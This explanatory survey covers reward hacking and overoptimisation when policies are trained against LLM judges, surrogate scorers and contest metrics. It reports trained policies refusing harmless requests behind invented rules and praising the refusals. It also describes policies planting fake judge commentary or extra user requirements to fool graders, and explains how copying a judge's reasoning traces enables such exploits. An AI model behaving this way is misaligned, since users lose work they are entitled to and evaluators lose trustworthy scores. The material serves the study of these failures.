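Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale University, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their *gold-standard judge*, the scorer that an experiment treats as the true measure of quality. This judge labelled the data for the surrogates and later evaluated the policies trained against them. The experiment can also represent a leaderboard, where the gold-standard judge is the organiser's scorer and the surrogates are a developer's copies of it.

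The prompts and answers came from Tulu 3, a public preference dataset. A pool of language models had written the answers, and the gold judge gave each one a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models to predict these scores.

They built two kinds of surrogate. The non-reasoning surrogates, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, output a score immediately. The reasoning surrogates, with up to 8 billion parameters, first write out their thinking. These learned from the gold judge's *reasoning traces*, the text it wrote before each verdict, as well as from its scores. They then had a round of GRPO with the reward

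reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold judge's score)² / 81

A prediction off by one point gets a reward of 0.99, one off by three points gets 0.89, and an invalid score gets −1. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. It reduced the share of the surrogates' outputs that were malformed from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how well each surrogate matched the gold judge on 738 held-out examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that counts large differences in score more heavily than small ones. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model without reasoning from 41.73 to 87.82.

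They then trained three policies with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The policies were trained on about 117,000 prompts that the surrogates had not been trained on. The gold judge periodically scored the policies on 1,000 other prompts, but its scores were not used for training.

### Policies that beat only the copy

Most policies trained against non-reasoning surrogates eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own surrogate. Under the gold judge, their scores rose at first and then fell, and by the end of training all of them showed severe reward hacking. Larger surrogates allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest did not prevent it.

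Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the largest non-reasoning surrogate and the Llama policy. The same decline appeared at every strength.

These policies had found errors in the surrogate's copy of the original scorer. On a leaderboard scored by gpt-oss-120b, the fully trained models would have done badly, and their developer would have seen nothing wrong in the surrogate's scores. Stopping training near the peak would have avoided much of the loss, but finding the peak requires some fresh scores from the original scorer, such as those the gold judge gave at intervals in this experiment.

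### Policies that also beat the original

Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning surrogates again reached nearly the maximum score on the surrogate, but this time their scores under the gold judge kept rising too, and rose fastest late in training. With the smallest reasoning surrogate, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the policies' gold-judge scores rose and then fell, but they peaked higher and fell less severely than with the non-reasoning surrogate of the same size.

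The policies trained on the larger reasoning surrogates did very well by the experiment's own measure, but their answers were useless. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter surrogate and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused a harmless request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added text praising the refusal as correct. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused to write any essay, and the gold judge gave the refusal a 9. The judge's reasoning trace shows that it treated the invented rule as real.

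The gold judge already had instructions to check for answers written to manipulate the score and to treat them as very poor. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but the judge still missed it.

The surrogate had therefore copied the gold judge closely enough to share a serious weakness, and the policy found it without further access to the gold judge.

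### The same policy on a public benchmark

Liu, Yu and colleagues then tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had no role in training the surrogate or the policy. It compared each answer with one from a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won, after a statistical adjustment for style.

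They also tested a second Llama policy, trained on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning surrogate that compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them separately.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained on the pairwise surrogate | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained on the single-answer surrogate | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
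| GPT-4.1, the judge itself | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model that mostly refused to write scored level with DeepSeek-R1 on creative writing. It also scored far above Nemotron, a Llama model tuned by NVIDIA for helpfulness, which has almost nine times as many parameters. The smaller model's strategy worked less well on the hard prompts, where it ranked in the middle of the table.

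The pairwise policy scored within the margin of error of o3 on both parts. Its answers also contained self-praise and text designed to mislead the judge. Some of this text restated the user's request with extra requirements that the answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these as the user's own and mark down the other model for ignoring them. Without the adjustment for style, the policy won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of the hard ones.

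The judge and the other models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how a current judge would respond. The transfer also depended on the starting policy. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies reached different levels on Arena-Hard-V2, and Liu, Yu and colleagues offer no explanation beyond suggesting that the difference lies in the base models.

### The role of reasoning traces

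The reasoning surrogates were trained on the gold judge's traces as well as its scores. To test whether this mattered, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained new 4- and 8-billion-parameter surrogates without the traces. These surrogates still reasoned before scoring, but they developed their reasoning through reinforcement learning guided only by the gold judge's scores.

On recorded answers, the 4-billion-parameter surrogate did almost as well without the traces (85.10) as with them (85.94). But policies trained on the version without traces did worse than those trained on the version with them. They scored highly on the surrogate and poorly under the gold judge, like policies trained on non-reasoning surrogates.

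| Surrogate | What it had from the gold judge | Agreement | Policies under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores and a rubric for each prompt | 89.72 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.10 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 85.99 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores and full traces | 85.94 | Kept rising |
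| 8B, reasoning | Scores and full traces | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and medium-length traces | 85.99 | Mixed, on average below full traces |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and short traces | 79.88 | More severe reward hacking than with medium traces |

A surrogate's agreement with the gold judge on recorded answers poorly predicted whether its policies would succeed. The 14-billion-parameter surrogate with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet its policies failed. The 4-billion-parameter surrogate with full traces produced successful policies, even though it agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14-billion-parameter surrogate.

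Agreement with the gold judge and policy performance were both better when the surrogates reasoned at greater length. When Liu, Yu and colleagues set the gold judge to reason at lower effort, the surrogates trained on its traces wrote an average of 43 or 200 tokens before scoring, compared with 982 at high effort. However, an ordinary Qwen3-4B model, which could reason but had not been trained on the gold judge's output, led to only small improvements under the gold judge.

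Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential, and suggest that detailed supervision on how a judge reaches a verdict may matter more than supervision on the verdict itself. A plausible explanation is that a score gives only the judge's verdict on one answer, while a trace shows what the judge focused on, what it assumed and which claims it accepted without checking. A surrogate that has learned these habits is more likely to judge unfamiliar answers as the gold judge would, and to make the same mistakes. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and it changed the training method as well as the information, because the surrogates trained without traces also skipped supervised fine-tuning.

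### Why scores alone may not be safe

The result supports hiding a judge's explanations from developers, because policies trained against the surrogates fooled the original judge only when the surrogates were built using those explanations.

The results from Liu, Yu and colleagues do not show that a judge is safe if it reveals only scores. They collected all their labels before training the policies, from answers that other models had written. A developer with queries left could get scores for the policy's new answers and use them to correct the surrogate, which would reduce the copying errors that caused the failures. The researchers didn't try this or train a policy on live scores from the gold judge, which would involve no copying errors. Even in the failed runs, the gold judge's scores rose before they fell, so a developer who stopped in time would have kept some of the gain.

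The Arena-Hard-V2 results show another limit of keeping a judge's reasoning secret. The Llama policies fooled GPT-4.1 without access to its explanations or scores. Their developer had copied a different judge, with open weights and visible reasoning, that had the same weakness. An organiser that hides its own judge's reasoning cannot also hide the reasoning of every similar model.

The study used one gold judge and one family of surrogates, so it is unclear how far its conclusions extend. The traces might matter less for a different judge, and traces from another reasoning model might have worked as well as the gold judge's own.

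### How far exploits transfer between judges

Despite the success against GPT-4.1, smaller experiments give mixed evidence on whether answers that fool one judge also fool others. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using rewards from Qwen judges of three sizes that did not see the correct answer. Wang then gave wrong answers that had fooled these judges to a judge from another family, Llama-3.2-3B.

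Even before training, judges accept some wrong answers, so Wang measured the increase as a share of the possible increase:

fooled fraction = (new acceptance rate − original acceptance rate) / (1 − original acceptance rate)

Both rates cover wrong answers only. If a judge originally accepts 45% of wrong answers, a fooled fraction of 0.36 means it now accepts about 65%. A fraction of 0 means no change, and a negative fraction means the judge has become harder to fool.

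Answers that fooled the weakest judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, hardly transferred to the Llama judge. The fooled fraction was 0.05 for the smaller policy and −0.18 for the larger one. Answers that fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges transferred partly, with fractions between 0.07 and 0.36. Some of the figures for the largest judge include correct answers that the marking program misread as wrong, so they may overstate the transfer.

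*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a stronger effect on the same kind of mathematics problem. Training a policy on a judge's verdicts raised its pass rate from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The paper attributes this to a blind spot shared across judge families and sizes.

These findings are compatible if some weaknesses are common to most language models and others are specific to a particular judge. In both mathematics experiments, the successful wrong answers were fluent and convincing, which could mislead any judge that doesn't work through the problem itself. A weak judge also makes many other mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, and a better judge may not make them. This would also explain why policies trained on poor surrogates failed under gpt-oss-120b, but nobody has tested the idea across a wide range of judges. Wang's transfer test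 covered one Llama judge, one subject and very small policies.

### A written copy

A copy of a scorer can also be text. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI searched for rubrics that would make an ordinary LLM judge reproduce a reward model's preferences. They wanted to understand and audit OpenAI's own reward models, which can pick up unintended biases from human preference data. Their method, ARGO, uses only the reward model's outputs, so in principle an outsider with black-box access could use it too.

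ARGO trains a language model to write rubrics with reinforcement learning. The model proposes several rubrics, and a fixed LLM judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers. A rubric earns a higher reward if the judge's preferences more closely match those of a reward model. The model then updates towards the better rubrics, and its next prompt includes information about its earlier attempts.

ARGO measures closeness by KL divergence, applied to the probability that each scorer prefers the first answer in a pair. If the reward model and the judge with its rubric both put this probability at 80%, the divergence is zero. If the judge instead puts it at 60%, the divergence is 0.09. At 40%, where the judge prefers the other answer, the divergence is 0.33. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average divergence.

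Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to general ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. For the general users, the best rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward model smoothing out noise in human choices. But their main results define accuracy as agreement with the reward model, and if this comparison does the same, the rubrics trained on that model's labels had a built-in advantage.

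A written copy is less exact than the best trained surrogates. The pairwise surrogates of Liu, Yu and colleagues agreed with their gold judge on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it, although the data and the scorers were different. But people can read a rubric. The rubric for general users ranked relevance and concrete content, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described users as valuing such content even if it had "minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though some of its buttons didn't work.

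The owner of a reward model can use this list to fix its faults, but a developer trying to raise a score could use it to find what the scorer overrates. Sodhi and colleagues caution that a single rubric may be too coarse for a varied set of tasks. They trained no policy on their rubrics, so it is unknown whether a policy trained on the written copy would also score well with the original.

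## How score and quality come apart under training

When a developer trains a policy on a scorer, the score usually keeps rising, but answer quality often improves at first and then stalls or falls. Training beyond that point is called *overoptimisation*, and it is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, which states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Selecting high scores also selects errors

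The score of any answer is the sum of two parts:

score = quality + error

The scorer's error is positive when it overrates an answer and negative when it underrates one. Suppose a policy writes five answers of quality 5, and the scorer's errors on them are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The errors average zero, but the answer with the highest score, 7, is the one the scorer overrates most, and it is no better than the other four.

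Usually quality varies too, and selection then picks up some of each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution:

expected lead in quality = lead in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores four points above average is probably about two points better than average. If the error has half the standard deviation of quality, quality accounts for 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and the same share of the answer's lead over the average is real.

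In this simple case, the score exaggerates the improvement, but quality still rises whenever the score does. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the errors have some other pattern.

### Random errors, biases and rare failures

Random errors mostly cancel out in training, though they can mislead best-of-n selection.

A bias is a scoring error tied to a feature of the answer, such as its length, polished style or confident tone. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* notes that LLM judges favour longer and more agreeable answers. A bias can start as a reasonable inference, for example when longer answers are better throughout a scorer's training data. But as Gao and colleagues point out, length may not have caused the quality. Informative answers tend to be long, but a policy can add words without adding information.

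Wording can also raise a score without improving quality. Wahi describes a production system in which one prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that the errors a policy inherited from an LLM judge were systematic rejections of correct answers. When several judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse, and combining the judges into a jury did not fix this.

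The third problem is a rare kind of answer that the scorer rates far too highly. If a policy writes such an answer once in 10,000 times, a check of 1,000 of its answers will miss it about 90% of the time, and the error will barely change the scorer's average accuracy. Training can still make these answers common, because each one earns an unusually high reward.

### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure in detail how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as their gold-standard judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. These smaller models served as surrogate scorers. The researchers optimised a policy against each one and tracked the policy's quality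 using the gold-standard judge.

Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: quality = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(a − b·log d)

Quality here is the gold judge's average score, set to zero for the starting policy and measured in standard deviations. The number a describes the early gain, and b describes the later loss. Both come from fitting the curves to data and differ between the two methods.

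For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is the natural one. Later theory, which Wahi cites, shows that this is an upper limit and not always the exact value.

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives these results:

| d | KL divergence | n, approximately | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
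| 2 | 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, with about 148 draws per prompt. At d = 3 it has fallen by a quarter, and at d = 4 the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. The surrogate's score grows roughly in proportion to d throughout, so it can't be used to detect this decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

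Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. A given KL divergence therefore does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. At equal surrogate scores, the two methods gave much more similar results, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in quality.

### What larger scorers and KL penalties changed

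Larger surrogates had a smaller b, which raises and delays the peak in quality. In the example above, cutting b from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the best quality from 1 to 1.25 and moves the peak from 148 draws to about 1,400. More labels also helped, although surrogates trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because its quality was higher at the start, but quality peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

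At any given KL divergence, quality was the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did raise the surrogate's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between score and quality. This result may depend on the training settings used.

They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the surrogate on fresh labels as the policy changes. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new surrogate for each, the formula predicts extra quality of

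b · d · log k

Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight, so a developer with some queries left would gain most from the first refresh. This calculation rests on simplifying assumptions that were not tested, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

### Later tests of the curves

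The pattern also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, though a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

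Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as the gold judge. They asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of labelled comparisons, M, and on the permitted KL divergence, K. Their theory predicts that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

More optimisation improves quality until the amount of optimisation, K, reaches about log M, where M is the number of labels. Beyond that, the labels hold too little information to guide it. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many labels justify about ten times as many draws. But the return is small, because going from 100,000 labels to a million raises √log M by less than 10%.

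To test the prediction, the researchers trained surrogates on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best quality each could reach with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest surrogate, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact shape of the curve. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. The researchers tested selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy. They also relied on the gold judge to find each peak.

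Later work also suggests that a more accurate scorer is not always a better one to train on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the immediate judges reached a higher peak score from the gold judge.

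In one case, a policy trained on a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a chess-style gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained on an unmodified judge of the same size was rated 542. The reasoning judges had learned only from the gold judge's verdicts, so the result is consistent with Liu, Yu and colleagues' finding that reasoning surrogates trained without the gold judge's traces did badly. However, the two types of judge also had different training methods, and a limited follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

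### Why heavy-tailed error can defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty should keep a policy close to the answers on which the scorer is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the scorer's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the starting policy's chance of writing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³, and that these extreme scores are all errors. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A new policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is higher by at least about 10 points (1% of 1,000), but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15.

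The policy can do better still by making the extreme answers rarer and their scores higher. If it gives answers scoring above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the average score still rises by at least 10 points, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.002. As t increases, the penalty shrinks towards zero without reducing the gain in score. Almost every answer is the same as before, so quality doesn't improve.

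With a light-tailed distribution, this strategy requires far too large a KL divergence. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a model would need a KL divergence of about 5,000 to give answers that score above 1,000 even 1% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit if quality is unbounded and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

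They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 strings written by a Llama model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

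A bounded scale prevents this failure, since an LLM judge that scores from 0 to 9 cannot be off by 1,000 points. Liu, Yu and colleagues still saw quality decline with that scale, despite a KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that such declines occur because error and quality are not independent, and they give an example of how this could happen. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exactly right except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it makes random, light-tailed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About one answer in a billion is good enough to score above 6, but about one in 800 is a mediocre answer that scores above 6 because of a large error. Nearly every answer with such a score is therefore mediocre.

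### Distance does not show which method is safest

Wahi argues in the September 2026 framework that even if KL divergence partly controls the problem, methods that move a policy less are not necessarily safer. The framework compares optimisation through weights (training), selection (best-of-n) and prompts (revising the instructions a model receives).

Distance does put a ceiling on the damage. If the scorer's error always lies within a range of width M, then

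change in average error ≤ M · √(KL / 2)

With scores and quality both between 0 and 1, M is at most 2. A KL divergence of 0.02 then limits the change to 0.2. At a KL divergence of 4, where quality peaked in the earlier example, the limit is 2.8, which is larger than the whole scale and so doesn't constrain the change.

A ceiling also doesn't show what a policy will do beneath it. Wahi gives a case with three equally good answers, one of which the scorer overrates. One policy moves far from the starting point but reduces the average error because it gives the overrated answer less often. Another increases the error by giving that answer more often, even though it moves only about a twentieth as far, measured by KL divergence.

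A larger example has five possible answers and two scorers with different flaws:

| Answer | Starting probability | Quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A scores the three common answers almost correctly and the two rare ones far too high. Average quality starts at 0.31. With scorer A, best-of-8 raises it to 0.68, mostly by selecting answer 3. Best-of-100 selects answers 4 and 5 so often that average quality drops to 0.29, slightly below where it started.

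Scorer B overrates the most common answer, so quality falls from the start, to 0.18 at best-of-2. A scorer with a rare flaw can therefore look excellent at low n, while one with a common flaw lowers quality immediately.

Wahi also calculated the results for idealised versions of training and prompt revision. With scorer A, whose flaw was rare, training first raised quality to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while prompt revision, which could change the probabilities only in a restricted way, ended with quality at 0.60. With scorer B, whose flaw was common, prompt revision did not protect quality, which fell to 0.04 while the score rose to 0.87.

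These exact calculations use invented numbers and no language model, so they can't tell us how often real scorers have either flaw, but they show that the rise and fall doesn't always happen. Wahi cites theoretical work on selection that allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline then improvement.

### Google DeepMind's debate experiments

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger policy than those in the earlier studies. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on an LLM judge's verdicts. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers kept the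 correct answers from the judge and used them only to measure accuracy.

In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the average of eight verdicts, so a solution that passed six times out of eight earned 0.75.

In the debate version, the same policy also acted as a critic. It read the solution and wrote a short argument against it, and the judge read both before deciding. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. Training improved both roles together. In a third set-up, an answer checker replaced the judge, which gave an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

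In the baseline, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert text made to look like commentary from the judge or a critic. About 90% of answers contained such text 30% of the way through training, and almost 100% did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Gao and colleagues had expected that stronger models might one day manipulate their scorers, and warned that their curves might not hold in that case.

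In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy learned to fool the judge in every set-up they tried. Asking the judge to compare two solutions made this happen sooner, and making the policy set out numbered steps lowered the peak.

With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

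| Training signal | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the gain of two percentage points. Most tasks that need a judge have no answer key to show when to stop training.

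Debate also helped more when the judge was weaker. The baseline failed faster when the judge had no hidden reasoning and was limited to fewer than 50 visible words. One round of criticism helped, and letting the policy reply to the critic helped further.

The critic could also fool the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The main results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. Even then it sometimes used bold type and capital letters, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues also report that a concurrent study on easier problems found higher accuracy, but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

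These results all come from mathematics, with a judge and policy from the same model family. On questions of style or judgment, a judge may find it harder to detect a persuasive wrong argument. Debate also requires adding a critic to the judge's input during training. A developer who wants better answers can do that, but a leaderboard judge that reads only the answer is closer to the baseline.

### Would a good enough scorer remove the problem?

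A scorer that ranked answers perfectly would avoid this problem, even if its scores were wrong. Wahi points out that if a scorer adds the same constant to the quality of every answer, selecting on its scores cannot lower quality. But the scorer must rank correctly every answer that the policy might write, including kinds that nobody has yet seen. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a score is impossible to exploit only if it puts all possible policies in the same order as true quality does.

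A more modest objection is that better scorers make overoptimisation small enough to ignore, and some evidence supports it. Larger surrogates had higher and later peaks in the 2022 experiments, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found substantial benefits from larger judges, even ones larger than the policy. Training against Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward model brought a small policy to almost the same accuracy as training on the answer key. A scorer can therefore be good enough for a particular policy, task and length of training.

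It is hard to know in advance whether a scorer is good enough to train against. In the creative-writing experiments, accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide. A scorer may also be good enough for one policy but not the next. DeepMind's judge could solve 66.7% of the unseen problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at the start, but the policy soon overtook it. Wang also cautions that LLM judges without special training are easy to exploit when used on mathematics.

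Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further, suggesting that strong optimisation will find flaws in "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent". They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments can't establish it because they deliberately used a judge weaker than the policy. The 2022 finding that a larger policy did not reach its peak any sooner is also evidence against the simple view that a more capable policy will exploit a scorer sooner, although those policies were far less capable.

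A leaderboard's organiser chooses the scorer, but developers choose the model and how long to train it. Developers who want the best answers have a reason to look for the point where quality peaks and stop there, while those who mainly want a high rank have a reason to keep training for as long as the organiser's score rises.

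## Contests whose metric became a training target

Developers were training systems on black-box quality metrics before leaderboards used LLM judges, and some entered those systems in contests ranked by the same or similar metrics. A few contests also collected human judgments of the entries, which show how much of the improvement on the metric was also apparent to people.

### Speech enhancement

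Speech enhancement removes noise from recorded speech. Researchers often compare systems by PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), an algorithm designed for telephone networks. It estimates how a listener would rate a recording. Anyone can run PESQ, so developers have never needed an organiser's permission to train on it.

In *MetricGAN*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019) set out to optimise a network directly for metrics like PESQ. They used a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks together. One cleans up the speech, and the other, the discriminator, learns to predict the metric's score. The first network can learn from the discriminator's gradients even if the metric has none. The discriminator is an early surrogate scorer, and training it alongside the first network lets it keep learning from scores on new outputs.

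*MetricGAN+* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), the method's successor, also needed only the metric's scores. It raised PESQ by 0.3 to 3.15 on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard dataset, the best result reported at the time. Because PESQ was also the training metric, this gain doesn't show whether listeners would have heard a matching improvement. *The PESQetarian* (2024) later addressed this problem, discussing the relevance of Goodhart's law for speech enhancement.

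PESQ needs a clean copy of the recording for comparison, and real recordings rarely have one. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020), in *DNSMOS*, trained a model at Microsoft to rate noise suppressors without a clean copy. The next version, *DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021), gives separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall quality. These scores correlated with human ratings at 0.94, 0.98 and 0.98, respectively. Microsoft offered the model to the public as a service on its Azure cloud platform.

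The organisers of the CHiME-7 UDASE challenge used DNSMOS as one of their measures for assessing entries, according to *Multi-CMGAN+/+* (2023), and their baseline system included an implementation of it. Entrants could therefore score as many recordings as they liked before submitting, but this doesn't show that anyone trained on DNSMOS for the challenge.

### Image generation

GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, checks whether a picture matches its prompt, such as by having the right number of objects in the right colours. It scores pictures with an object detector, Mask2Former, rather than a language model, and developers can run the detector themselves. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) still uses Mask2Former for its GenEval results.

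*Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained flow matching models, a class of image generators, with the same kind of reinforcement learning used for language models. To check for side effects, it compared learning curves with and without a KL penalty on three tasks and showed how the images changed during training. GenEval scores images with an object detector, so a generator trained on it in this way would also learn from the detector's mistakes.

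GenEval's detector may now be wrong about most of the images it marks as failures. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for controlling image generators, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of the paper's images that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 (83.7%) met the requirements. *EPIC* attributes this to benchmark drift, in which an old scorer becomes less reliable as the systems it grades change, and prefers GenEval 2, a 2025 successor designed to address the problem.

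If the audit is right, training this system on GenEval would mostly change images that already matched their prompts. However, the audit used another model rather than people to recheck the images, and it didn't look for bad images that had passed. Its result also favors a system that had scored below two rivals on the original benchmark.

### The 2025 translation contest

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest in which teams translate the same unseen texts. In 2025, 36 teams entered its general task, and the organisers added 24 other systems, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers published an automatic ranking in August and one based on human evaluation in November.

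Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, explain the automatic ranking, AutoRank. For most languages it combined five scorers:

- GPT-4.1 and another language model, Command A, acted as LLM judges.
- XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, two models trained to imitate human ratings, compared each translation with a professional one, called the reference.
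- CometKiwi-XL, also trained on human ratings, needed only the original text and the translation.

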